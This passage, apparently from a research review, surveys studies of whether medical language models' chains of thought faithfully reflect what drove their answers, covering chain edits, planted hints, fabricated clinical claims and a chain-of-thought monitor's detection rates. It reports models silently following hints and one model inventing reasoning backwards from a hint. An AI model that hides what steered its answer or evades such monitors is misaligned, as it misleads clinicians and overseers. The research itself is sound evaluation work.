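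To find out whether the chain matters, an evaluator has to change it and see whether the answer changes too. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic developed most of the methods now in use in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which was not about medicine. Suppose a model writes the following about the embolism case:

> 1. The patient had a knee replaced two weeks ago, which raises the risk of a clot.
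> 2. The left calf is swollen and tender, which suggests a clot in the leg.
> 3. The radiograph is clear and there is no fever, so pneumonia is unlikely.
> 4. The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

The evaluator can do any of the following:

- cut the chain short, for example by keeping only step 1 and demanding an answer at once
- delete a step or corrupt it, for example by changing step 2 to "both calves are normal"
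- replace the whole chain with filler, such as a row of dots
- ask for the answer with no reasoning, in a separate run

The model gives the answer *g*(*x*, *c*) to question *x* after chain *c*. Tests that cut, corrupt or replace the chain compare this answer with *g*(*x*, *c′*), where *c′* is the altered chain. If the answers differ, something in the chain affected the answer. If they are the same, the chain may still have mattered, because *x* contains everything needed to solve the case again. For example, if a test inserts "both calves are normal" into the chain, the model can still use the swollen calf described in the case and correctly keep its diagnosis. The answer can also stay the same because chains repeat information. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), edits to a single step rarely mattered, apparently because the models could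 recover the answer from the other steps.

A changed answer can mislead too. Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may change just because the edited chain is unlike anything the model would write. *CRoS* (2026) notes that cutting a chain short removes information along with the reasoning. Tests that edit the chain therefore need an irrelevant edit of the same size for comparison, just as tests that edit the case do.

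Asking for an answer with no reasoning measures something else, namely whether writing the chain makes the answers better.

### An audit of 14 models

The largest medical study of this kind is *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026). They applied 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the reasoning chain and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 generated responses. The medical questions came from four benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, the medical part of MMLU, and PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. Eleven of the 14 models were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including two trained to reason at length. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All 14 are well behind the best models of late 2026.

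Their main measure is the chain-decoupling rate, or CDR. They changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or reversed a word for severity ("mild" became "severe"). The model then answered the edited question from scratch, and they recorded whether the new chain mentioned the change and whether the answer moved. For the 11 open models, the 10,615 results were:

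| | Answer stayed the same (%) | Answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the change | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The CDR, which measures how often the chain didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same, was 72.9%. A word-matching rule decided whether a chain mentioned the edit, but the overall figure was almost the same (74.3%) when a language model judged the chains by meaning. Individual models ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B, which often changed its answer without mentioning the edit, to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, which wrote very short chains.

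The high CDR is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the chain doesn't produce the answer. In one of their examples, the edit changes "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug as before. The model misread the question, but its answer matched its chain, as we would expect if the chain produced the answer. The 16.6% in which the answer changed but the chain didn't reflect the edit is better evidence of a disconnect between the two.

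Keeping the same answer after an edit was also usually acceptable, because few edits clearly called for a new one. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. That figure includes ambiguous questions, and both clinicians agreed that the original answer still held for only 60.4%. About a quarter of the sample had an irrelevant sentence added, a type of edit the CDR doesn't cover, and one clinician rated 26.9% of the edited questions as invalid.

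The chains still mentioned the change only 10.5% of the time. How serious this is depends on the edit, but the CDR counts all edits alike. Judging by how often each type could be applied, about 60% of the edits changed the patient's age or sex. A doctor might reasonably not mention that a patient is 75 rather than 55, but should notice that an adult has become a five-year-old or that a fever has gone.

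### Editing the chain itself

Xu and colleagues also edited the chains and left the questions as they were. Average accuracy hardly moved. The median change across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. But as with edits to the case, a steady score can hide many changed answers. The share of answers that changed, for the seven open models with figures for all three edits, was:

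| Model | Chain cut short (%) | One step deleted (%) | Neutral sentence inserted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 22 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 14 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Meditron-7B | 53 | 43 | 40 |
| Med42-8B | 23 | 12 | 5 |

The inserted sentence is a control because it adds nothing relevant. Cutting the chain short changed the answer more often than inserting the sentence did, by 8 to 18 percentage points, so the answers depended on the chain to some extent.

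These figures may well understate the dependence, because the edits were mild. After cutting a chain short, the researchers let the model continue it, so it could restore the missing steps. The edit they describe as substituting "a decisive token" changed a randomly chosen number by at most 7, and that number could be a step label. The inserted sentences, such as a reminder about the order of operations, were written for mathematics problems. None of the edits inserted a false clinical finding, such as "both calves are normal."

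One of the secondary measures is also easy to satisfy. It counts an answer as surviving truncation if the answer stays the same after at least one of three cuts to the reasoning, and the smallest cut keeps three quarters of the steps. Xu and colleagues report that 93% of answers survived for the two models trained to reason at length.

Finally, the team compared answers with and without a request for reasoning. For nine open models, the median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower when it reasoned and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower. Such large drops suggest that the reasoning influenced these two models' answers and made them worse. The audit's results agree with *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks with clinical text and warned that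 asking for reasoning may make models less reliable.

### Harmful changes, and what "decorative" means

The two clinicians also judged 75 cases in which a model had changed its answer after an edit to the question. One considered 17.3% of the new answers harmful and the other 33.3%. They agreed that ten were harmful, or 13.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 23%. These percentages are shares of changed answers, not of all edits. Xu and colleagues' automatic measure of danger, which searches the answers for words such as "sepsis" and "stroke", flagged only 2 of the 75 because it missed harmful choices of treatment, so it can't replace clinical review.

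Xu and colleagues could not calculate a CDR for the three closed models because they had stored only the letter of each answer to the edited questions. They also had no direct-answer baseline for these models. The models' accuracy barely changed after edits to the chain, and 5 to 10% of their answers changed after edits that altered clinical details. Both results are consistent with the chain having no effect on the answer, but also with the model detecting a damaged chain and solving the question again.

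Xu and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They don't claim to have shown that such chains are unfaithful, which is the stronger charge that a chain misdescribes what drove the answer. When an expert recognises a disease at a glance and then gives a tidy reconstruction, the reconstruction is decorative in this sense, but it may be accurate. A chain can also be unfaithful without being decorative, if the answer depends on every step but the chain never mentions the hint that shaped those steps.

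### Hiding the evidence that the model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered with up to five steps of reasoning, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then removed one step at a time and ran the model again. The answer changed for 10 to 12% of the steps, and the paper is often cited for the finding that only about 10% of reasoning steps matter.

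The prompts in the appendix show that the researchers replaced the quoted phrase in the *question* with the word "REDACTED" and had the model write new reasoning for the altered question. They didn't remove anything from the reasoning itself. The experiment therefore tests whether the answer depends on each finding the model cites, much like the edits in the previous section. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call it the only clinical study of its kind they found, and they too describe it as redacting reasoning steps.

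A low figure is unsurprising in such a test because a sound diagnosis usually rests on several findings. In the researchers' example, a baby has silver hair, pale skin, recurrent bacterial infections and unusual white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. They hid the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that bacterial infections had put him in hospital several times. As Jiang and colleagues note, hiding one item at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that the remaining text makes redundant.

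Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, and they see this as a sign that the explanations were made up afterwards. They compare two rates. The damage rate is the average share of removals that made a right answer wrong, among questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the average share that made a wrong answer right, among questions it first got wrong. The rescue rates were higher, but they rest on only 8 to 14 questions per model. Multiplying each rate by its number of questions gives the effect of an average removal on all 100:

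| Model | Right at first | Wrong at first | Damage rate (%) | Rescue rate (%) | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 11 | 9 | 22 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

For each model, removals turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, by a factor of about two to five. The net losses match the falls in accuracy in the study's appendix (2, 8 and 5 points). The main text gives Claude's fall as 1 point, which is evidently a mistake.

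Even the rescues may be partly noise, since the researchers used the models' default settings and don't report rerunning the unedited questions.

### Stronger edits to the chain

Other researchers have put false statements into the chain and seen larger effects. *Med-Agentic* (2026) describes a medical model that interprets images and writes its reasoning in labelled segments. The researchers edited one segment, kept the image, the question and the rest of the chain fixed, and had the model write only a new final answer. Across 6,033 cases, the answer changed 4.6% of the time when they deleted an irrelevant segment, 13.4% when they deleted a relevant one of the same length, and 22.8% when they replaced an observation with one that contradicted it. Before looking at the new answers, they had specified which diagnosis would fit each false observation, and 72.4% of the changed answers moved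 towards that diagnosis. When they restored the original text, every answer returned to the original.

This is much better evidence that the answers depend on the written reasoning than a change in accuracy would be, because the answers moved in a predicted direction and the deletions had a suitable control. However, it comes from a single model trained to reason in this format, and 77% of its answers stayed the same despite a false observation. The model still had access to the image, so it may have checked it again.

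The size of the effect depends heavily on which part of the chain is false. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited the reasoning of four Qwen3 models on general-knowledge questions, with the source documents still available. Deleting an important step made 5 to 16% of the correct answers wrong, while replacing the answer named in the chain with a wrong one did so for 40 to 64%. In 28 to 42% of cases, the model gave the inserted answer. This shows that models tend to copy the conclusion in their chain, but it reveals little about whether the earlier steps led to it.

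Such tests matter to a doctor who wants the diagnosis to change when they correct a model's reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on four non-medical tasks in which a fixed rule determines the final answer from an intermediate result, such as a checklist or query. On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time, but the verdict matched the checklist both before and after the checklist was edited in only about 49% of cases. On most tasks, the models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it, which is the opposite of what a supervising doctor needs.

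The problem largely disappeared when a separate tool worked out the answer from the checklist. A hospital could do the same with the Wells score by having the model fill in the items and an ordinary program add up the points. If a doctor then corrected "no recent surgery", the total would always rise by 1.5. The score would always follow from the items, though the model could still fill them in incorrectly.

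### Whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought, without further checks, doesn't explain how a model reached its answer. They consider an explanation faithful if the conclusion depends on the stated steps and no important cause is left out. They also ask for sound logic, but less strictly, because an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning.

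Their main reason for doubt is that a language model processes information along many routes at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. They cite research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Redundant routes also explain why deleting a step often has no effect, since another route can supply the answer.

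Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false, since any summary of a vast parallel computation has to leave things out. They took chains that earlier tests had classed as unfaithful for not mentioning a planted hint, and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% changed for Llama-3.2-3B. Where the answer changed, the chain had affected it even though it omitted the hint. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions were not medical.

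The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and they too want tests that intervene on the model. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain needn't report every internal computation and that tests with hints can overstate the problem. They still disagree, largely about how much an omission matters. In medicine, that depends on what the chain leaves out. Readers don't need to know how the model recognised the word "calf". But if the model chose embolism because the referral letter suggested it, an explanation that lists only the surgery and the calf would make the diagnosis look like an independent second opinion.

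Some researchers defend written reasoning because a textbook explanation gives a doctor something to check, even if the model reached the answer another way. Barez and colleagues agree but warn that a persuasive explanation can hide a systematic error. They answer the objection that people also rationalise by arguing that a doctor's account can be checked against records and qualifications, and that researchers can examine a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

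### When the answer is likely to need the chain

Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that on hard problems the chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. They conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) supports this. Cutting off the later steps removed only padding when a model had reached its answer early, but it removed work the model still needed on tasks that required more computation.

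Long calculations are the clearest medical example. Suppose the patient with the embolism weighs 80 kg, the hospital's protocol is 18 units of heparin (an anticoagulant) per kilogram per hour, and the solution contains 100 units per millilitre. The model has to calculate the dose, 1,440 units an hour, and then the infusion rate, 14.4 millilitres an hour. If an evaluator changes 1,440 to 1,840 in the chain, a model that relies on its written steps will answer 18.4. One that still answers 14.4 has redone the calculation or found the answer another way. Because the edited chain implies one exact answer, the result is much easier to interpret than a changed diagnosis.

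Difficult diagnoses are another likely case, though the evidence is mixed. Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, adapted the open model Gemma 4 31B and tested it on the 217 counterfactual pairs of MamaBench. The model got both cases right in 53.5% of pairs when it answered directly, and in 63.6% when it reasoned first and the researchers prompted it to finish. When they instead cut it off at 3,000 tokens and counted missing answers as wrong, it scored 45.2%, which would have made reasoning look harmful. An evaluator comparing the two modes should therefore check that the model finished its reasoning.

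The unfinished chains also suggest that the model wrote some of its reasoning after it had decided on a diagnosis. In 94 cases, the model ran out of space or otherwise failed to give a usable answer. It had already stated a diagnosis in the chain in 75 of them, and in 67 of those 75 it gave the same diagnosis when prompted to finish.

Results on other tasks vary with the model and the material:

- On hard cases with several images, *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) reports that reasoning usually added 5 to 7 points.
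- In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL were not consistently better than the ordinary ones. On kidney cases, the largest model's score fell from 0.983 to 0.759.
- On MedQA and another set of exam questions, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found only small gains from switching on reasoning in Qwen models.
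- On the hardest part of HealthBench, a test based on health conversations, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a gain of 0.85 points for Gemma 4 31B and 9.61 for KMed-31B, a medical model built on it. KMed-31B's two modes are separately trained models, so the larger gain may come from the training.

Better performance with written reasoning doesn't prove that the model uses the content of the steps. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed, presumably by allowing more computation. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's performance with its real reasoning and with filler of the same length.

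The direct-answer run also identifies the cases where editing the chain is most informative, which are those the model gets wrong when answering directly and right when it reasons first. If a model diagnoses the embolism correctly without writing anything, it can do so again after someone damages its chain, so an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether it relied on the chain.

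## Testing whether the written reasoning admits what influenced the answer

Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on it, but not whether something it doesn't mention also influenced the answer. Nobody has a full list of what influences a model, so an evaluator can't check an explanation against one. The hint test avoids this problem by adding an influence the evaluator knows about.

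### The hint test

With the embolism case, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the original case several times and confirm that the model usually diagnoses pulmonary embolism.
2. Add a cue that favours a wrong diagnosis, such as "Seen at a walk-in clinic yesterday: pneumonia", and run the case again.
3. Record whether the model now diagnoses pneumonia. The share of cases in which it gives the hinted answer is the *uptake*, which means little without the share that got the same answer before the hint.
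4. If the answer has moved to the hint, check whether the explanation mentions the clinic's diagnosis.

An explanation that cites only the chest pain and breathlessness omits the one thing that changed between the two runs.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023, using non-medical questions. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the next question too, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, reasoning models disclosed such influences somewhat more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

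Hospital records can also contain misleading hints, such as a wrong diagnosis that clinicians copy from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history (Linzmayer and Elhadad, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, 2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai tested a similar problem by inserting one false recommendation into real discharge summaries, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One summary told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The nine models they tested often repeated such advice.

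### A one-line hint to three commercial models

Afolabi and colleagues ran the hint test on the same 100 MedQA questions they had used for hiding evidence. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. When the hint was correct, the models followed it in 99 or 100 cases. When it was wrong, the results were:

| Model | Right without a hint | Right with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
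|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

Claude followed the wrong hint about as often when it mentioned the hint (41 of 51 cases) as when it didn't (39 of 49). It never mentioned a correct hint. Apparently it mentioned a hint only when the hint conflicted with the answer it would otherwise have given, so it may have detected the conflict and followed the hint anyway. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, 2026) found something similar with real patients' questions, where models often answered as if a false premise were true even after detecting it.

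The disclosure figures are lower bounds. Afolabi and colleagues searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" but not for ones such as "despite the hint", and a model with four sentences for its explanation may use them all for medical content and leave out the hint. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have mentioned the hint in reasoning that the user never sees.

In a second experiment, three worked examples came before each question, and the correct answer to all three was B. This barely affected the models. When the right answer to the test question was not B, they chose B only 1 or 2% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but there was little influence to disclose. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be less sensitive to position than the ones Turpin tested, or that MedQA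 questions may be too easy to show the effect.

### False evidence and false assertions

A hint such as "The correct answer is B" contains no medical content, but misleading material in a medical record often does. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write false clinical claims for 10,932 questions, with each claim supporting a particular wrong option. They tested seven models in 11 configurations, running four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. A single false claim lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these (45.4% of the originally correct answers) switched to the option the claim supported.

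The supposed source of the claim made a large difference. Claims attributed to a guideline or other authority overturned 69.5% of right answers and claims with no stated source overturned 65.2%, compared with 18.5% for claims attributed to the patient. Zhou and colleagues also report that invented exceptions and contraindications overturned far more right answers (64.1%) than irrelevant details did (20.9%). But in the part of the benchmark that Linzmayer and Elhadad used, 787 of the 952 claims based on irrelevant details were attributed to the patient, so the source may explain much of that difference.

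More reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered the share of right answers that GPT-5.4 lost from 39.6% to 36.1%, but raised it from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Warning three of the models that the added text might be false reduced their losses by 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search looked more promising. On the hardest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its right answers without search and 16.1% with it, but each percentage comes from only about 30 questions.

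A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked a sample of 89 items and found that the original answer still held in 84.3% of them. For the rest, a changed answer may not have been a mistake. The panel also judged that 38.2% of a sample of responses were wrong, had absorbed the false claim and could cause serious harm. Most of the answers in that sample (84%) were wrong, so 38.2% isn't an estimate of how often such claims lead to harmful answers.

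Linzmayer and Elhadad took 8,627 of the questions and compared each false claim with a bare assertion of the same wrong answer, attributed to the same source. If the false claim cited a guideline, for instance, the assertion was "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B." They tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and R1-14B (a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the cue supported.

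| Model | No cue (%) | Fabricated evidence (%) | Bare assertion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 |

All three models followed the assertion more often than the evidence, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.4. A likely explanation is that a model can check a false clinical claim against its medical knowledge, but can't check the assertion that way, and GPT-5.4 has more medical knowledge. In a prompt that looks like an exam, the assertion may also resemble an answer key.

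The effect again depended on the source. The assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 points more often when it came from an authority, 53 when no source was stated, and only 4 when it came from the patient. GPT-5.4 can evidently keep its own answer when there is little reason to trust the source.

### What the trace contains and what the user sees

A reasoning model produces a reasoning trace, its full chain of thought, and then a response, the answer and explanation shown to the user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their frontier models, so Linzmayer and Elhadad could compare traces with responses only for the open models and had to judge GPT-5.4 by its responses. They used 1,153 questions that gave no source for the cue, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each trace or response mentioned the cue. On a sample of 100, GPT-4.1 agreed with a human reader 97% of the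 time.

Depending on the model and the type of cue, 81 to 98% of traces mentioned the cue, compared with 7 to 90% of responses. These ranges include cases in which the model ignored the cue. The counts that Linzmayer and Elhadad give for their monitoring experiment make it possible to look only at the answers that adopted the false option:

| Model | Answers that adopted the false option | Cue missing from the trace (%) | Cue missing from the response (%) |
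|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 1,779 | 12 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,401 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 976 | trace withheld | 64 |

The reasoning trace of gpt-oss-120b almost always mentioned the cue, but its response usually gave no sign of it. This is a serious problem for hospitals that use commercial models, because they get only the response.

Responses mentioned fabricated evidence much more often than assertions (48% versus 13% of the time for GPT-5.4, and 90% versus 27% for R1-14B). But Linzmayer and Elhadad used an easier standard for evidence. A response counted as mentioning an assertion only if it referred to the assertion itself, but it counted as mentioning evidence if it merely repeated the false claim, even when it presented the claim as the model's own knowledge. A doctor reading such a response could check the claim but couldn't tell where it came from.

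When a response didn't mention the assertion, the model had still followed it 61 to 88% of the time, compared with only 2 to 15% for fabricated evidence that went unmentioned. This is probably because it is easy to adopt an answer without saying who suggested it, but hard to argue from a false fact without stating it.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether another model could detect the influence. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the original case, without the cue, together with either the trace or the response, and had it score how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had steered the answer. The table gives the share of steered answers it detected, with false alarms allowed on 5% of answers to unaltered cases. "Guidance" means that the prompt described typical signs of outside influence.

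| Text that the monitor read | Caught without guidance (%) | Caught with guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 46 | 78 |
| R1-14B, trace | 18 | 41 |
| R1-14B, response | 18 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b, response | 9 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11 | 19 |

The 78% is optimistic because the researchers based the guidance on the same data they used to test it. The monitor also saw the case without the cue, so any reference to a hint or an unfamiliar claim stood out. It would lack this advantage in a hospital, where it would normally read the same record as the model, including the false note.

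Even if the monitor catches 78% of the answers steered by misleading notes, most of its alarms could be false. If the notes steered 20 of every 1,000 answers, the monitor would catch about 16 of them and raise 49 false alarms. If it could read only GPT-5.4's responses, it would catch about 4 and still raise 49 false alarms.

### Finding where the influence builds up

Some traces reach the false answer without ever mentioning the cue. To find out how this happens, Linzmayer and Elhadad used a transplant test developed by Uzay Macar and colleagues. Suppose R1-14B gets the embolism case with the added line "The correct answer is pneumonia". It writes 80 sentences that never refer to this line, and answers pneumonia. The test then has four steps:

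1. Cut the trace after the fourth sentence and discard the rest.
2. Attach those four sentences to the original case, without the added line, as though the model had just written them.
3. Let the model continue from there and answer. Do this 30 times and record how often it answers pneumonia.
4. Repeat with the first eight sentences, the first twelve and so on to the end.

The new prompt doesn't contain the hint, so if the model answers pneumonia more often than it did for the original case, the transplanted sentences must be the cause. The rate will normally be high by the end of the trace, which contains the conclusion, so what matters is how early it rises. An early rise would suggest that the hint slanted the reasoning from the start, for example by making the model play down the swollen calf. A late rise would suggest that most of the reasoning was neutral and that the hint took effect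 near the conclusion.

The researchers applied this to 40 silent traces from R1-14B, 20 for each type of cue. The false answer typically reached a rate of 50% at 0.35 of the trace's length when the cue was fabricated evidence, and at 0.72 when it was a bare assertion. In another 40 traces, the model had resisted the cue without mentioning it. For these, the researchers attached the sentences to the case *with* the cue, and the false answer's rate fell to 50% at 0.29 of the trace for evidence and 0.55 for assertions.

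The test gives good evidence that a cue can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions it, at least in these traces. The difference in timing is less certain. All the traces came from one small model, R1-14B, and the researchers chose questions on which the cue clearly raised the rate of the false answer. They also had no matched traces from unaltered cases. R1-14B may often settle on an answer late even without a cue, and the late rise would then be weak evidence about how assertions work.

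### Whether accurate models are worse at resisting and disclosing hints

*MedOmni-45°*, a benchmark by Ji, Guo and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, measures models' accuracy, how well they resist hints and whether they disclose them. The researchers added seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, a supposed guideline and a reminder of the model's own "previous" answer, to 1,804 medical questions. Each kind of hint had two versions, which pointed to different options. The seven models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

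GPT-4o had the highest accuracy (82.8%) but disclosed hints only about 20 to 30% of the time. QwQ-32B had the lowest accuracy (78.2%), disclosed hints up to 84% of the time, and resisted them more than average. Reminders of a previous answer rarely changed the models' answers, but on average fewer than 10% of explanations disclosed these reminders or hints built into the structure of the prompt.

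Ji and colleagues combined resistance and disclosure into a safety score, which had a correlation of −0.53 with accuracy (95% confidence interval about −0.92 to 0.37). Seven models are too few to establish the universal trade-off they describe, and less than five points of accuracy separated the best model from the worst. One of the seven, o4-mini-high, often wrote no reasoning and got no disclosure score.

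The benchmark's name refers to a plot of safety against accuracy, on which a model with equal scores lies on the 45° line. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°. The angle measures only the balance between the two scores, so a model that scored 30% on both would reach a perfect 45°.

The printed formula for disclosure also has a problem. It gives the share of all hinted questions on which the model both followed the hint and mentioned it, so a model that resisted every hint would score zero. The reported scores make sense only as shares of the hints the model followed, which is how the results caption describes them. On the questions from the public MedMCQA collection, resistance and disclosure had a correlation of −0.72, which means that models that were easier to sway tended to disclose more. Ji and colleagues interpret it as showing that they disclosed less.

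Guideline hints were among the least harmful in this benchmark, while claims from an authority were the most harmful in MedMisBench. The two benchmarks used different wording and different models, so a hospital can't assume that a cue one model resists will be harmless to another.

### Comparing the findings a model cites with those that matter

A hint test can reveal only the influences that somebody thought to plant. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a broader method that starts with the details already in the question. Another model, GPT-4o, divides the case into concepts, such as the patient's vital signs or mental state, and removes them one at a time. For each concept *C* in a question *x*, the researchers estimate two quantities:

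- *Effect* is how much the model's answers change without the concept, *D*(*P*(answer | *x* without *C*) ‖ *P*(answer | *x*)). *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
- *Mention rate* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and edited questions.

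The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between how much each concept affects the model's answer and how often the model cites it. The score is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answer, and negative if it mostly cites those that don't.

Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 MedQA questions, with 50 responses to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking could easily differ on other questions.

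In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food and fluids. The model has to choose a long-term treatment. Removing her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than removing any other concept (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A hint test would miss this kind of omission because nobody planted a hint. GPT-4o also scored low on this question, but its score means less. None of the three concepts reported for it had an effect above 0.04, so the correlation depends largely on noise.

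The method can miss the effect of findings that support each other, as can hiding one piece of evidence at a time. A model that cites those findings will then look unfaithful. A single score also may not show what kind of omission occurred. On a separate test of social bias, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, but its explanations hid bias more often. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the effect of safety training, which is arguably less harmful.

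### Whether silence about a hint proves unfaithfulness

Sometimes the written reasoning omits a hint because the hint had no effect on the answer. When Linzmayer and Elhadad reran unaltered questions that R1-14B had answered correctly, 20.5% of the new answers were wrong and 5.2% matched the option that the cues would have supported. GPT-5.4 chose that option on 5.2% of questions without any cue and on 21.5% with fabricated evidence, so roughly a quarter of the answers that seemed to follow the evidence might have occurred without it. For bare assertions, the figure is about a tenth.

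Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a hint that is missing from one explanation turns up in others. They had small models write up to 128 explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 explanations. Extra explanations made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the explanations that left out the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

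That is only limited reassurance for a doctor, who normally reads one explanation. If each explanation independently mentions the hint with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁶, which is about 90% when *q* is 13%. A model could therefore score very well on the measure and still leave the hint out of most of its explanations.

Barez and colleagues regard any notable amount of unfaithfulness as dangerous. They also describe a case that goes beyond omission, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to invent an intermediate value. A medical equivalent would be a model that reads "pneumonia" in an old note and then reports crackles that nobody heard.

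If faithfulness means reporting what determined the answer, an explanation that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful even when everything it says is true. This is a smaller failure than inventing a finding. Evaluators should count the two separately, because a doctor can check an invented finding against the patient but can't check an influence the explanation omits.

### When following a hint is reasonable

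Most hint tests treat every move towards a wrong hint as an error, but the model isn't told that the hint is wrong. A doctor would also take a colleague's diagnosis into account. How much it should count depends on how reliable the colleague is and how strong the other evidence is.

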